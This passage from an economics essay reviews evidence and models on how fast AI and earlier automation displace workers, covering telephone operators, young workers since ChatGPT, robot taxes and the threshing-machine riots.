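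If a technology makes one kind of work 10% more productive and *θ* is 3, the value the economists use, the immediate effect depends only on *η*, because no new generation has entered the workforce yet. If *η* is 3, relative employment in that work rises by 10% and the relative wage by about 3%. If *η* is 0, nobody changes jobs and the relative wage rises by nearly 7%. The higher wage then attracts young people, but employment in that work can grow only as fast as the young replace the old, which takes decades.

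Adão and colleagues compared two episodes in American census records of men aged 16 to 64. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line raised demand for workers such as machinists and toolmakers, and employment in manufacturing-intensive occupations rose quickly. Between 1900 and 1940, the employment response was only 21% larger among men under 30 than among older men. Within a decade of 1980, information technology had raised the relative pay of occupations that used it heavily, including scientists and managers, but their relative employment did not grow until after 2000. In this second episode, the employment response was 124% larger among men under 30 than among older men, whose response was too small to distinguish from zero.

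To find out why, they scored occupations on how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved. The occupations that gained from computers differed much more from the rest of the economy than those that had gained from factory machinery. The model closely reproduces the computer episode with *η* at zero, and the factory episode with a very large *η*. In the model, people already working when computers arrived could expect to live through only about half of the adjustment, while the factory workers of 1900 could expect to live through nearly all of it.

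Wages rose decades before employment did, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that computers improved slowly, because wages would then have risen slowly too. The measure of tasks is less certain, since no comprehensive data exist for 1900 and the economists applied modern scores to the older occupations. They also don't claim that skill specificity explains the whole difference between the two episodes.

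Both episodes created work that people wanted to move into. In a replacement, displaced workers have to move into whatever work is left, so low *η* means unemployment or a worse job instead of a missed opportunity. In a later summary, Adão and colleagues suggest that people may adapt quickly to AI they can use with their existing skills, as seems true of language models so far, and slowly to systems that need specialised skills. Both cases assume that people use AI as a tool. As machines come closer to parity, there are fewer kinds of work to retrain for, and the ability to learn a new trade is worth less if machines will soon do that work too.

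### Telephone operators

Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until dial telephones let customers place calls themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this change to compare operators who lost their jobs with people who would have become operators later.

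"Answering the Call of Automation" covers 2,846 smaller American cities, 261 of which had changed to dial telephone service by 1940, and uses AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the changes. In cities of this size, the telephone company typically converted all its customers at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators then fell immediately by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of employment in that age group. Because turnover was high, the change may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the worst-affected age groups.

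Following the existing operators was harder, because most women changed their names when they married and so disappeared from linked census records. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them ten years later. They compared operators in cities that had switched to dial with operators elsewhere, and with women in other jobs who matched them in age, family and neighbourhood. Operators whose exchange had switched were less likely to be working at all, and those still working were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Older women in particular left the workforce.

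Women who reached working age after the change were no less likely to have a job than those who came before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, on similar pay, or worked in restaurants, often for less. Feigenbaum and Gross add in a summary for the Cato Institute that these women did not turn to marriage or childbearing instead. Local wages do not appear to have fallen much, though wage data for the period are limited. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new work for the women whom the telephone companies no longer needed.

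This is good but limited evidence for the assumption behind the retirement arithmetic, because only one occupation vanished and office work was expanding at the time. In manufacturing cities, and in places where the Depression had weakened demand, more jobs seem to have been lost than created. The harm to existing operators was also probably smaller than it would be today, because many women of that generation left paid work as they grew older anyway. Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation* adds that operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs in which a woman could have a career, so its loss hurt those who had meant to stay.

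The speed of replacement depends on where one measures it. AT&T needed nearly a century to automate its operators' work nationally. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how almost every other activity in the business depended on the operators, and to automatic switching being profitable at first only in large markets. By the arithmetic above, a replacement that slow should cause almost no dismissals, but this one consisted of thousands of local replacements, and for the operators in any one small city *T* was close to zero. A gradual national change protects current workers only if each employer also changes gradually, or if workers can move to a place where the change hasn't happened yet.

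### What losing a job costs

A displaced worker usually finds another job, so the cost depends on how much less that job pays and for how long. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured this with American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, who were unlikely to have been picked for poor work. They added up each man's lost earnings over the next 20 years, giving later losses less weight by discounting them at 5% a year.

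NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* reports that men under 50 who lost a job they had held for at least three years lost an average of $77,557 in earnings, in 2000 dollars. The average loss was 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. With future earnings discounted, these losses are equivalent to pay cuts of about 11% and 22% for 20 years.

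On these figures, faster replacement displaces more people and, by displacing them together, raises unemployment, so that each of them loses more. Suppose an occupation employing a large part of the workforce disappears over 20 years while unemployment stays below 6%. At least half the incumbents lose their jobs and 1.4 years' earnings each, which averages 0.7 years across all incumbents. If the occupation disappears in 10 years and pushes unemployment above 8%, three-quarters lose their jobs and 2.8 years' earnings each, and the average loss triples to 2.1 years.

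That calculation probably understates the harm to people whose whole occupation disappears. A man who lost his job at one steelworks could in principle look for the same work at another. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* bases its account of job loss on the difference in recovery between people who return to their occupation and people who have to switch, and nobody can return once machines do the work everywhere. The same paper notes that the best of the economic models Davis and von Wachter tested predicted losses of under 3% of future earnings, while the actual losses were 11% in expansions and 18.6% in recessions. A forecast based on such models would greatly understate how much workers lose in a fast replacement.

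The men Davis and von Wachter studied lived through ordinary recessions, in which output fell. Replacing workers with cheaper machines would raise output, and a government could use some of the gain to compensate people. The Social Security records cover only earnings, so they would not include that compensation.

### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

A worker can keep a job for life without sharing much in what the machines produce. According to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. At those average rates, a worker's output would have grown by about 29% over a 40-year career, and the buying power of his wages by about 8%.

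Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s. In Allen's account, the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of labour and land. Wages began to rise in line with productivity only after the middle of the century, too late for anyone who had started work in 1780 and for most of their children.

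Other economic historians accept that real wages grew little but dispute the cause. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the price of what workers made, and fell behind only when measured against the price of what workers bought. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the slow wage growth to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down as more people competed for work. It also estimates that productivity grew only 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860, so there was not much extra output to share.

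If Crafts is right, British industrialisation is weak evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners, but stronger evidence against relying on a slow pace to protect workers. The change lasted more than two generations, long enough for nearly everyone working at its start to retire before it ended, yet people born well after it began still gained little. Cutting jobs only as workers leave protects people from dismissal in mid-career but has no effect on what the next job pays.

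### Young workers since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best current figures on age. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could affect, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with that in June 2026.

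Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, employment rose by about 10%. The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring, as the rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell. Starting pay for those hired showed no clear relation to exposure.

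Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, which distinguish handing a task over from getting help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly get help. The decline was steepest in the American states where people use Claude most.

The three economists say that these are descriptions, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, above all in education. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. That correction may go too far, because formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that language models reproduce best.

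The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI started the decline. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began falling back before ChatGPT existed. Of the 30-point relative decline since the 2020 peak, about 13 points only undid the boom. The other 17 came later, but the divergence was already visible in 2023, and in September of that year fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI is a better explanation for the widening since 2025 than for the start of the divergence. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young workers most, since they depend on hiring to enter an occupation.

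The gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the ADP firms showed 13 points over the same period. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed work. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources show similar gaps, of 21 and 23 points. The decline is therefore probably real in office work, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to young Americans as a whole. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

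### The remote-work explanation

Beginners learn a lot from sitting near people who know the job, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home has less reason to hire anyone who needs teaching. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler tested this explanation in 2026 and found that much of the link between AI exposure and employment disappears once they account for remote work. Most occupations that people can do from home are also ones that AI can affect, so the two influences are easy to confuse.

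Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own payroll data. Accounting for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for young workers in jobs that AI can affect but that people have to do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires.

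The disagreement most likely comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles, and judged who was junior by their role. Payroll records are a better source on this point because they give each person's age and show whether the firm pays them, though they cover only ADP's clients. The two explanations may also overlap. Firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because work that people can send to a colleague at home is also work they can send to a machine.

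### Does AI reverse the usual pattern?

First jobs have become scarcer in the most exposed fifth of occupations even though total employment there grew by about 4% over the period, a little less than the 6% for all workers in the sample. A shortage of first jobs is familiar in shrinking occupations, where employers cut staff by hiring fewer people. In these growing occupations, employers have instead been shifting from beginners to experienced people.

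This differs from the computer era, when young workers moved into the new work and older workers stayed in their existing jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models substitute for codified knowledge, the rules and procedures that courses and manuals can teach, and complement tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The payroll data fit this explanation loosely. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, but the link between codified knowledge and weak employment among the young is not statistically significant after correcting for education.

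The young also had an advantage in Adão and colleagues' model because they could see which skills would pay and learn those. That is much harder when the technology changes faster than a course of study. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months, and at that rate it would double twelve times during a four-year degree. Nobody knows whether that rate will continue, and this uncertainty also makes it harder for an eighteen-year-old to choose a subject.

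The young women who would have become telephone operators found other work, and so far most of today's young workers seem to have done the same. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 2%, though employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11%. Telephone operating also accounted for only about 2% of young women's jobs, whereas the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for 57% of the jobs of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample. If employers stopped hiring beginners for most of those jobs, secretarial and restaurant work could not absorb them all. New firms might, but the main ADP sample leaves out such firms because it follows only those that existed throughout the period.

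Experienced workers are safe for now because machines still do some things badly, and they will be safe only as long as that remains true. Occupations also need to hire beginners to have experienced workers later. After a ten-year hiring freeze, an occupation has nobody with less than ten years' practice, and a quarter of its people have retired. Employers would then have to train newcomers or hand more of the work to machines. If machines were good enough by then, someone who is 45 today would find at 55 that her skills no longer protected her, with perhaps ten years left to work. People now in their early twenties would be in their thirties and might never have got started.

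## Whether slowing the replacement would leave people better off

A slower replacement would give workers more time to retire, retrain or move, but everyone would wait longer for what the machines could produce. Governments could slow the replacement by taxing the use of existing machines or by holding back the development of better ones. Economists find a better case for the tax, but they mostly assume that people will have other work to move into.

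### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out when wages rise and when they fall as machines take over more tasks. It divides jobs into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, putting it into words and reading the students' faces. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, called the automation frontier, and none above it. The frontier advances steadily as computing improves. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, extra output of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

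Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier, *K* the stock of machines and other capital, and *L* the number of workers. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. Workers earn more than capital as long as they are scarcer in the tasks only they can do than capital is in the automated ones, which means

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

If automation goes so far that some workers have to do tasks that machines do equally well, competition pushes every wage down to what a unit of capital earns, which is the floor for wages in this model.

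Some small numbers show how this works. If there is one worker and tasks substitute for each other as poorly as in the earlier ten-task example (*σ* = 0.5), the wage above the floor is

*w* = (1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)²,

as a multiple of the wage with no automation. The table compares an economy that has 9 units of capital per worker with one that has 99.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 9 units of capital | Wage with 99 units of capital |
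|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 30.3 |
| 99% or more | 1 | 1 |

Automating a task raises total output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each worker's labor. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. In the economy with 9 units of capital, output grows from 6.9 to 10 as automation goes from 70% to 90%, while the wage falls by three-quarters. More capital delays the fall, so wages depend on how quickly saving adds capital relative to how quickly automation spreads.

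If some tasks always remain beyond the machines, and capital grows fast enough, wages can rise forever. But if there is a limit to how difficult a task people can do, machines eventually pass it, and wages then fall to their minimum however much people have saved. Wages can also fall while people still have plenty of tasks to do, if automation advances faster than the supply of capital grows.

### How fast is too fast

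Korinek and Suh also derive the speed at which automation starts to hurt wages, for the case where some human tasks always remain. Let *a* be the rate at which the remaining human tasks shrink each year, and *G* the rate at which capital grows once machines do nearly everything. In the long run:

- if *a* is at most (1 − *σ*)*G*, wages grow at *a*/(1 − *σ*);
- if *a* is between (1 − *σ*)*G* and *G*, wages grow at (*G* − *a*)/*σ*;
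- if *a* is above *G*, wages fall to the floor.

With the values they use, *G* is 18% a year and *σ* is 0.5.

| Human tasks lost each year | Time for the remaining tasks to halve | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% a year |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% a year |
| 9% | 8 years | 18% a year |
| 15% | 5 years | 6% a year |
| 20% | 3.5 years | Wages fall to the floor |

The 1% row is the model's "business as usual" scenario, in which output grows by about 2% a year, much as it has in rich countries over the past century. Wages grow fastest when automation is nine times quicker than in this scenario. The model therefore supports limiting the speed of automation, but not slowing it to its historical pace.

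Nobody knows where the limit would be in practice. The 18% comes from assuming that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output every year once machines can do everything. If it produced a quarter of a unit, *G* would be 5.5% and wages would grow fastest if automation proceeded at 2.75% a year. A government aiming for the 9% in the table would then push wages down to the floor.

The simulations of full automation use Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If machines take over the last task after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first but collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Based on the paper's starting values, they fall to a little over a third of their initial level. Output ends up growing by 18% a year, and a summary in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes a more than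 tenfold expansion.

In another scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again. Slower automation would help here, because wages collapse only when capital lags behind automation. Nine years is nearly a quarter of a career, so even a temporary collapse could do lasting damage to the people who lived through it.

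### What the higher wages would cost

Korinek and Suh then ask what a government would do if it wanted wages to grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would let automation run freely for the first 14 years, then keep machines out of many of the remaining tasks. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually grows to almost everything the economy could have produced.

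In this model, the same household owns the capital and does the work, so full automation makes it richer even as its wages collapse. Holding machines back helps only people who live mainly on wages and get little income from capital. A government could instead tax the owners and give the money to those people. In the simulations, wages start at about 66% of output. At 18% growth, output would rise by 66% in about three years, and the increase alone could then cover everyone's former wages. A government might not collect and hand out that much, but if it could, a long delay would give up a lot of output.

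Two extensions of the model also weaken the link between slow automation and good wages. One adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If that resource receives 10% of national income, wages under business as usual peak after about 10 years and reach the floor after 25, even though machines never take over the last tasks. As output grows, the fixed resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation at almost any speed outpaces capital accumulation.

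The other extension lets machines do research. The better technology that results raises the return on everything, including labour, and can lift wages again after they have collapsed. Slower automation of research would delay that recovery. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two extensions, so we can't tell from the model whether research would overcome a shortage of land or energy.

### Wages after full automation

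*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a less gloomy forecast for wages once machines can do everything. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, defines AGI as knowing how to do any valuable work with enough computing. Computing stays scarce, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing that the job would otherwise need. If that computing rents for $30,000 a year, the worker can earn up to $30,000 a year, however rich the economy becomes.

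Output then grows with the supply of computing while wages stay the same, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Some work may remain entirely human because growth doesn't depend on it, and Restrepo's examples include hospitality and crafts. These jobs would still pay no more than the cost of automating them, since employers would otherwise replace the workers.

He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things as they did before. If they could earn more there than outside, the move would benefit the economy, and in a competitive market it would already have happened. Wages outside must therefore be at least as high as in the zone.

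This result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing and where human skill is the only other scarce resource. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages at full automation are no lower than wages with no automation (see the first and last rows of the earlier table). Today's wages are higher because people work with buildings, machines and land. Workers in a zone without AGI would have to bid for these against the machine economy, which is close to Moravec's worry about robots driving up the price of matter and space. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. The guaranteed minimum could therefore be well below what people earn now. It also applies to workers as a group, so some could lose heavily even if total wages rose.

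How abruptly workers' wages fall depends on what holds automation back. If the constraint is computing, machines take over each task gradually as capacity grows, and no wage changes suddenly. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, firms can switch as soon as someone finds a method, and wages can drop at once. If AI research paused while companies kept installing chips, the drop would come later but could be larger, because more idle capacity would be ready to take over when research resumed.

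### A tax that fades away

Slowing the replacement can leave people better off even when everyone gains in the end. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study new technology that eventually raises all wages but hurts some workers along the way. In their model, machines become able to do some kinds of work, and the wage for that work falls to the machine's cost, including any tax. Workers leave at a steady rate, since it takes time to find another job or learn another skill. Workers who have moved earn more than before, while those still waiting to move earn less.

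The government in the model cannot tell who has lost out because of a machine. It can, however, tax machines and share the revenue equally. Apart from notation, the best tax rate at any moment is

*τ* = Σ (*W*/*M*) · (*V*/*V̄* − 1) · *E*,

added up over all groups of workers. *W* is a group's total pay and *M* is spending on the machine. *V* is the social value of giving the group an extra dollar, and *V̄* is the average of that value over the whole population. *E* is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the machine rises by 1%.

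Suppose a group's total pay is twice the spending on machines, an extra dollar is worth 20% more to its members than to the average person, and 1% more machines lower their wage by 0.2%. The group then adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. After half of the group has left for other work, its total pay halves and the contribution falls to 4 points if nothing else changes. Once everyone has left, the tax no longer protects anyone and should be zero.

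Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs in American offices, shops, factories and transport after 1985, and to the rise in American imports from China after 1991. By 2007, the incomes of workers who held routine jobs in 1985 had grown by 16% less than those of comparable workers.

| | Routine jobs | Imports from China |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers moving to other work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
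| Their welfare loss with no tax | 1% to 3% | 9.5% to 12% |
| Best tax in the early years | 7.5% to 10% (1985–1995) | 5% to 10% (1991–2000) |
| Year the tax falls to 1%, in the least gradual variant | 2020 | 2005 |
| Their welfare with the tax | No loss, or a gain of up to 1% | A loss of less than 9% |

The tax helps routine workers much more than it helps workers who faced Chinese competition. The latter were only 1.6% of the workforce but lost far more per person, and a tax of 5% to 10% makes up for only a small part of that loss. Workers changed jobs slowly in both cases. At 2.7% a year, it would take about 26 years for half the people in the automated jobs to leave through job changes alone.

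The tax also gives workers less reason to look for other work, because it protects their current wages. When workers respond this way, the best tax still starts above zero but has to be phased out sooner.

These results support slowing the use of machines, but not their invention. In both episodes, Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technological progress, even without a tax. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and the government taxes it $500. Only firms that barely benefited from the machine give it up, so the economy loses little, and the government has $500 to hand out for each machine still in use. If slower progress instead makes the machine cost $500 more, workers get the same protection, but the extra $500 goes to the real resources needed to make the machine, so the government can't hand it out. In the model, once the best tax is in place, faster progress always makes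 people better off on the whole.

Paying the affected workers directly would be better still, because it would not interfere with production, but those workers are hard to identify. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offers training and extended benefits to people who lose work to imports, but it has to certify each case. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to trade.

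João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles would tax robots only until today's routine workers have retired, because young people can train for other work. If careers last 40 years, the tax could last that long too, though it would help fewer workers each year as they retired.

### Workers who cannot borrow

The taxes described so far give up some output to make the outcome fairer. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that firms automate too fast even if we ignore fairness. A worker replaced by a machine earns less for some years, and then her earnings partly recover. She would like to borrow against her later income, but banks seldom lend to people between jobs, so a dollar now is worth much more to her than a dollar in ten years.

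A firm deciding whether to automate compares present and future dollars at the market interest rate, which reflects how people who are not short of money value the two. It ignores that automating cuts displaced workers' pay when they can least afford it. Slowing automation gives these workers more income early on but sacrifices some output later. In the basic version of the model, the right combination of a tax and labour-market policy makes them better off and leaves other workers no worse off.

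Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed model to American wages since 1980. In that model, half of the automation takes place within 16 years without intervention. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

The benefits of slowing automation are small. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, or $400 a year for a household that spends $50,000. Other workers lose 0.19% ($95) and later generations lose 0.08% ($40). The overall gain is 0.20%. In the working paper of the same title, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated the overall gain at 4%, or about 6% for a government that also valued equality, and recommended slowing automation by at least half. The published gain is a twentieth of the earlier estimate, so these models are better evidence that some slowing helps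 than of how much it helps.

Cash payments could replace the tax, but Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a government would have to give the average automated worker about $20,000 to help as much as the tax does. That would cost vastly more than the present budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance. A cheaper first step may be to end existing subsidies for automation, which would slow adoption as a small tax would and save the government money. Beraja and Zorzi cite research showing that the American tax system favours automation over other investment, and South Korea has already cut its tax credits for automation.

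### When the change is faster than the models

Both sets of estimates describe a replacement spread over decades. Stretching it from 16 years to 22 makes it about 38% longer, and the same proportional delay would turn a four-year replacement into one of five and a half years. If people moved to other work at the 2.7% a year that Lehr and Restrepo measured, 10% would have moved after four years and 14% after five and a half. Most would lose their jobs in either case. A tax would have to delay a fast replacement by decades before many workers had moved, and the loss of output would be correspondingly large.

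These models also track workers as they move from automated jobs to better ones. If machines were taking over everything, there would be no better jobs to move to. In Lehr and Restrepo's formula, if all workers lost equally, *V*/*V̄* − 1 and the tax would both be zero for every group, even though the workers would be worse off. This is because the formula shifts income between groups of workers and leaves out a separate class of people who own the machines.

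A delay would still help workers in that situation. Each extra year would bring another year's pay and a chance to save, and some would reach retirement. But a two-year delay would give someone 20 years from retirement only two more years of wages before the same loss. A share in the income from machines would help people in that position far more than a delay.

Permanently reserving some work for people would do more for wages than delaying the automation of that work. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that society keeps for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh show that such jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything, but only if they made up a large part of the economy. By their equations, if a law reserved a fifth of all tasks for people and technology didn't otherwise improve, wages could rise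 to nearly three times their present level. Wages and output would then stop rising because extra capital would no longer earn enough to be worth saving for.

Such rules might also be hard to maintain. If machines became clearly fairer judges than people, it would be difficult to tell a defendant that he must have a human one. If robots became good enough, customers might not even notice when a business broke a law requiring human service.

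### Slowing down alone

A country that slowed the replacement by itself would face competition from imports. In Lehr and Restrepo's equations, a cheap import affects the worker who competes with it in the same way as a cheap machine. If one country taxed software that answers customers' questions and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour's firms could sell the service for less. Workers in the first country would lose their jobs to imports instead of machines, and their government would collect no tax on the software.

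A country acting alone could also tax imports. This is practical for clothes arriving at a port but much harder for work that arrives over the internet. The country therefore has more control over work that someone has to do on the spot, such as nursing, building or teaching young children, than over programming or bookkeeping. Unfortunately, the work it can protect most easily is mostly the work that machines are likely to take over last.

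An agreement between countries to slow down would solve this, but each country would gain by letting the others slow down while it sold to their customers. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, which none of these models includes. Delay also harms people by postponing any medical advances the machines would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs this harm against the risks of going faster.

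### The calls to pace AI in 2026

The best-known recent proposals to slow AI are mainly about safety and have little to do with employment. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The proposed delay is an "extra year or two" to make the systems safer. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also asks for time, mainly for safety reasons.

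Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to let evaluators in too, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. According to the Associated Press, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

An extra year or two would change little for workers. If 2.7% of those affected moved to other work each year and another 2% retired, about 9% would have left the affected jobs after two years. The proposals would also slow the development of new systems while leaving firms free to use existing ones, and Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing development. All these economists assume that machines do what their owners want, so their results are not an argument against pacing AI for safety. Two years would, however, be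 long enough for a legislature to pass a law on who should receive the income from machines, and most workers would have more to gain from that law than from the delay.

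## When disruption becomes a political crisis, and why slow change can also go wrong

Job losses seldom cause a political crisis by themselves. Employers dismiss people every week, and most of them look for other work without rioting or changing their vote. A crisis becomes more likely when many people in the same place lose their jobs at once, when losses mount faster than the government responds, and when those affected can organise.

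Speed has its clearest effect on the government's response. Suppose a government takes no notice until machines hold 10% of the work in an occupation, then needs eight years to pass a law, find the money and set up a scheme. Machines eventually take over the same amount of work at any speed, but the share they hold when the scheme opens varies widely. On the logistic curve, it is 21% if the replacement time is 40 years, 39% if it is 20 years and 79% if it is 10. If the replacement time is four years, machines already hold nearly all the work.

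### The threshing machine riots

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a hand flail. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and few farmers bought them until after 1810. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Women and boys could run it, so the men it replaced did not get better jobs in exchange.

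The "Captain Swing" riots began among labourers in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties over the next two years, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Machines were only one of the labourers' troubles. The harvest was poor, landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to graze animals, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in official farm surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1%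 of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but they were no poorer or more crowded, and had been no more riotous before 1830. Using only the differences in machine numbers due to soil, the two economists estimated that each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

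This figure is too large to take literally. The records contain about 600 machines, which at that rate would account for more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The records probably omit most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever advertised one. If the records are equally incomplete everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each machine caused closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the estimate of how many they caused.

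Caprettini and Voth counted machines without measuring how quickly they arrived, so a parish that got one in 1805 counts the same as a parish that got one in 1829. Machines had been spreading for two decades before 1830, yet during that time the parishes with suitable soil were no more restless than the others. Records of earlier riots are thin, but the losses seem to have built up quietly until a bad year led to unrest, which suggests that a fairly slow change can end in a sudden crisis.

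The riots also depended on whether labourers had another way to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because they couldn't use the soil method on the smaller groups. If the comparisons are right, the pace that matters is how fast people lose work compared with how fast they can find another living.

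England had a system of poor relief, but it was already under strain, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as more jobs are lost, because they let a society accept the technology without ruining the people it displaces. The rioters may also have slowed the technology. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where they had been active. This claim deserves less weight than the rest because the abstract of the published article leaves it out.

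### Robots, AI and votes

Workers displaced by machines today can vote, and in western Europe their votes have shifted. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now work in a shop, so a person's current job is a poor measure of how robots have affected them. The researchers instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots arrived, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. People with higher exposure by this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to immigrants, traditional values and the effects of globalisation.

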